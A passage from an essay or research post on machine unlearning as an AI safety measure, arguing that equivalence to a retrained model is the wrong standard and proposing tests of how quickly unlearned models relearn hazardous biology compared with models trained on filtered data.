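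One definition of true forgetting is equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. For safety, this standard is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because an unlearned model could differ from the retrained one in harmless ways without making dangerous knowledge any easier to extract. It is too weak because even a model that never saw the material can learn it later, and the protein experiments suggest that this may be easy for an attacker with the right data. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to consider both whether any dangerous knowledge is left and how hard it would be to teach the model what is missing.

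The two views mostly concern different attackers, so a company can accept both. It can use suppression in a service it monitors, provided its safety case relies on how well the whole system resists misuse and doesn't claim that the model lacks the knowledge. That safety case no longer holds if the company later publishes the weights or someone steals them.

To show that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, a developer needs to compare it with a control model that never learned the material. Such controls are rare for knowledge learned in pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues have published matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then check whether it relearns hazardous biology faster than the filtered one.
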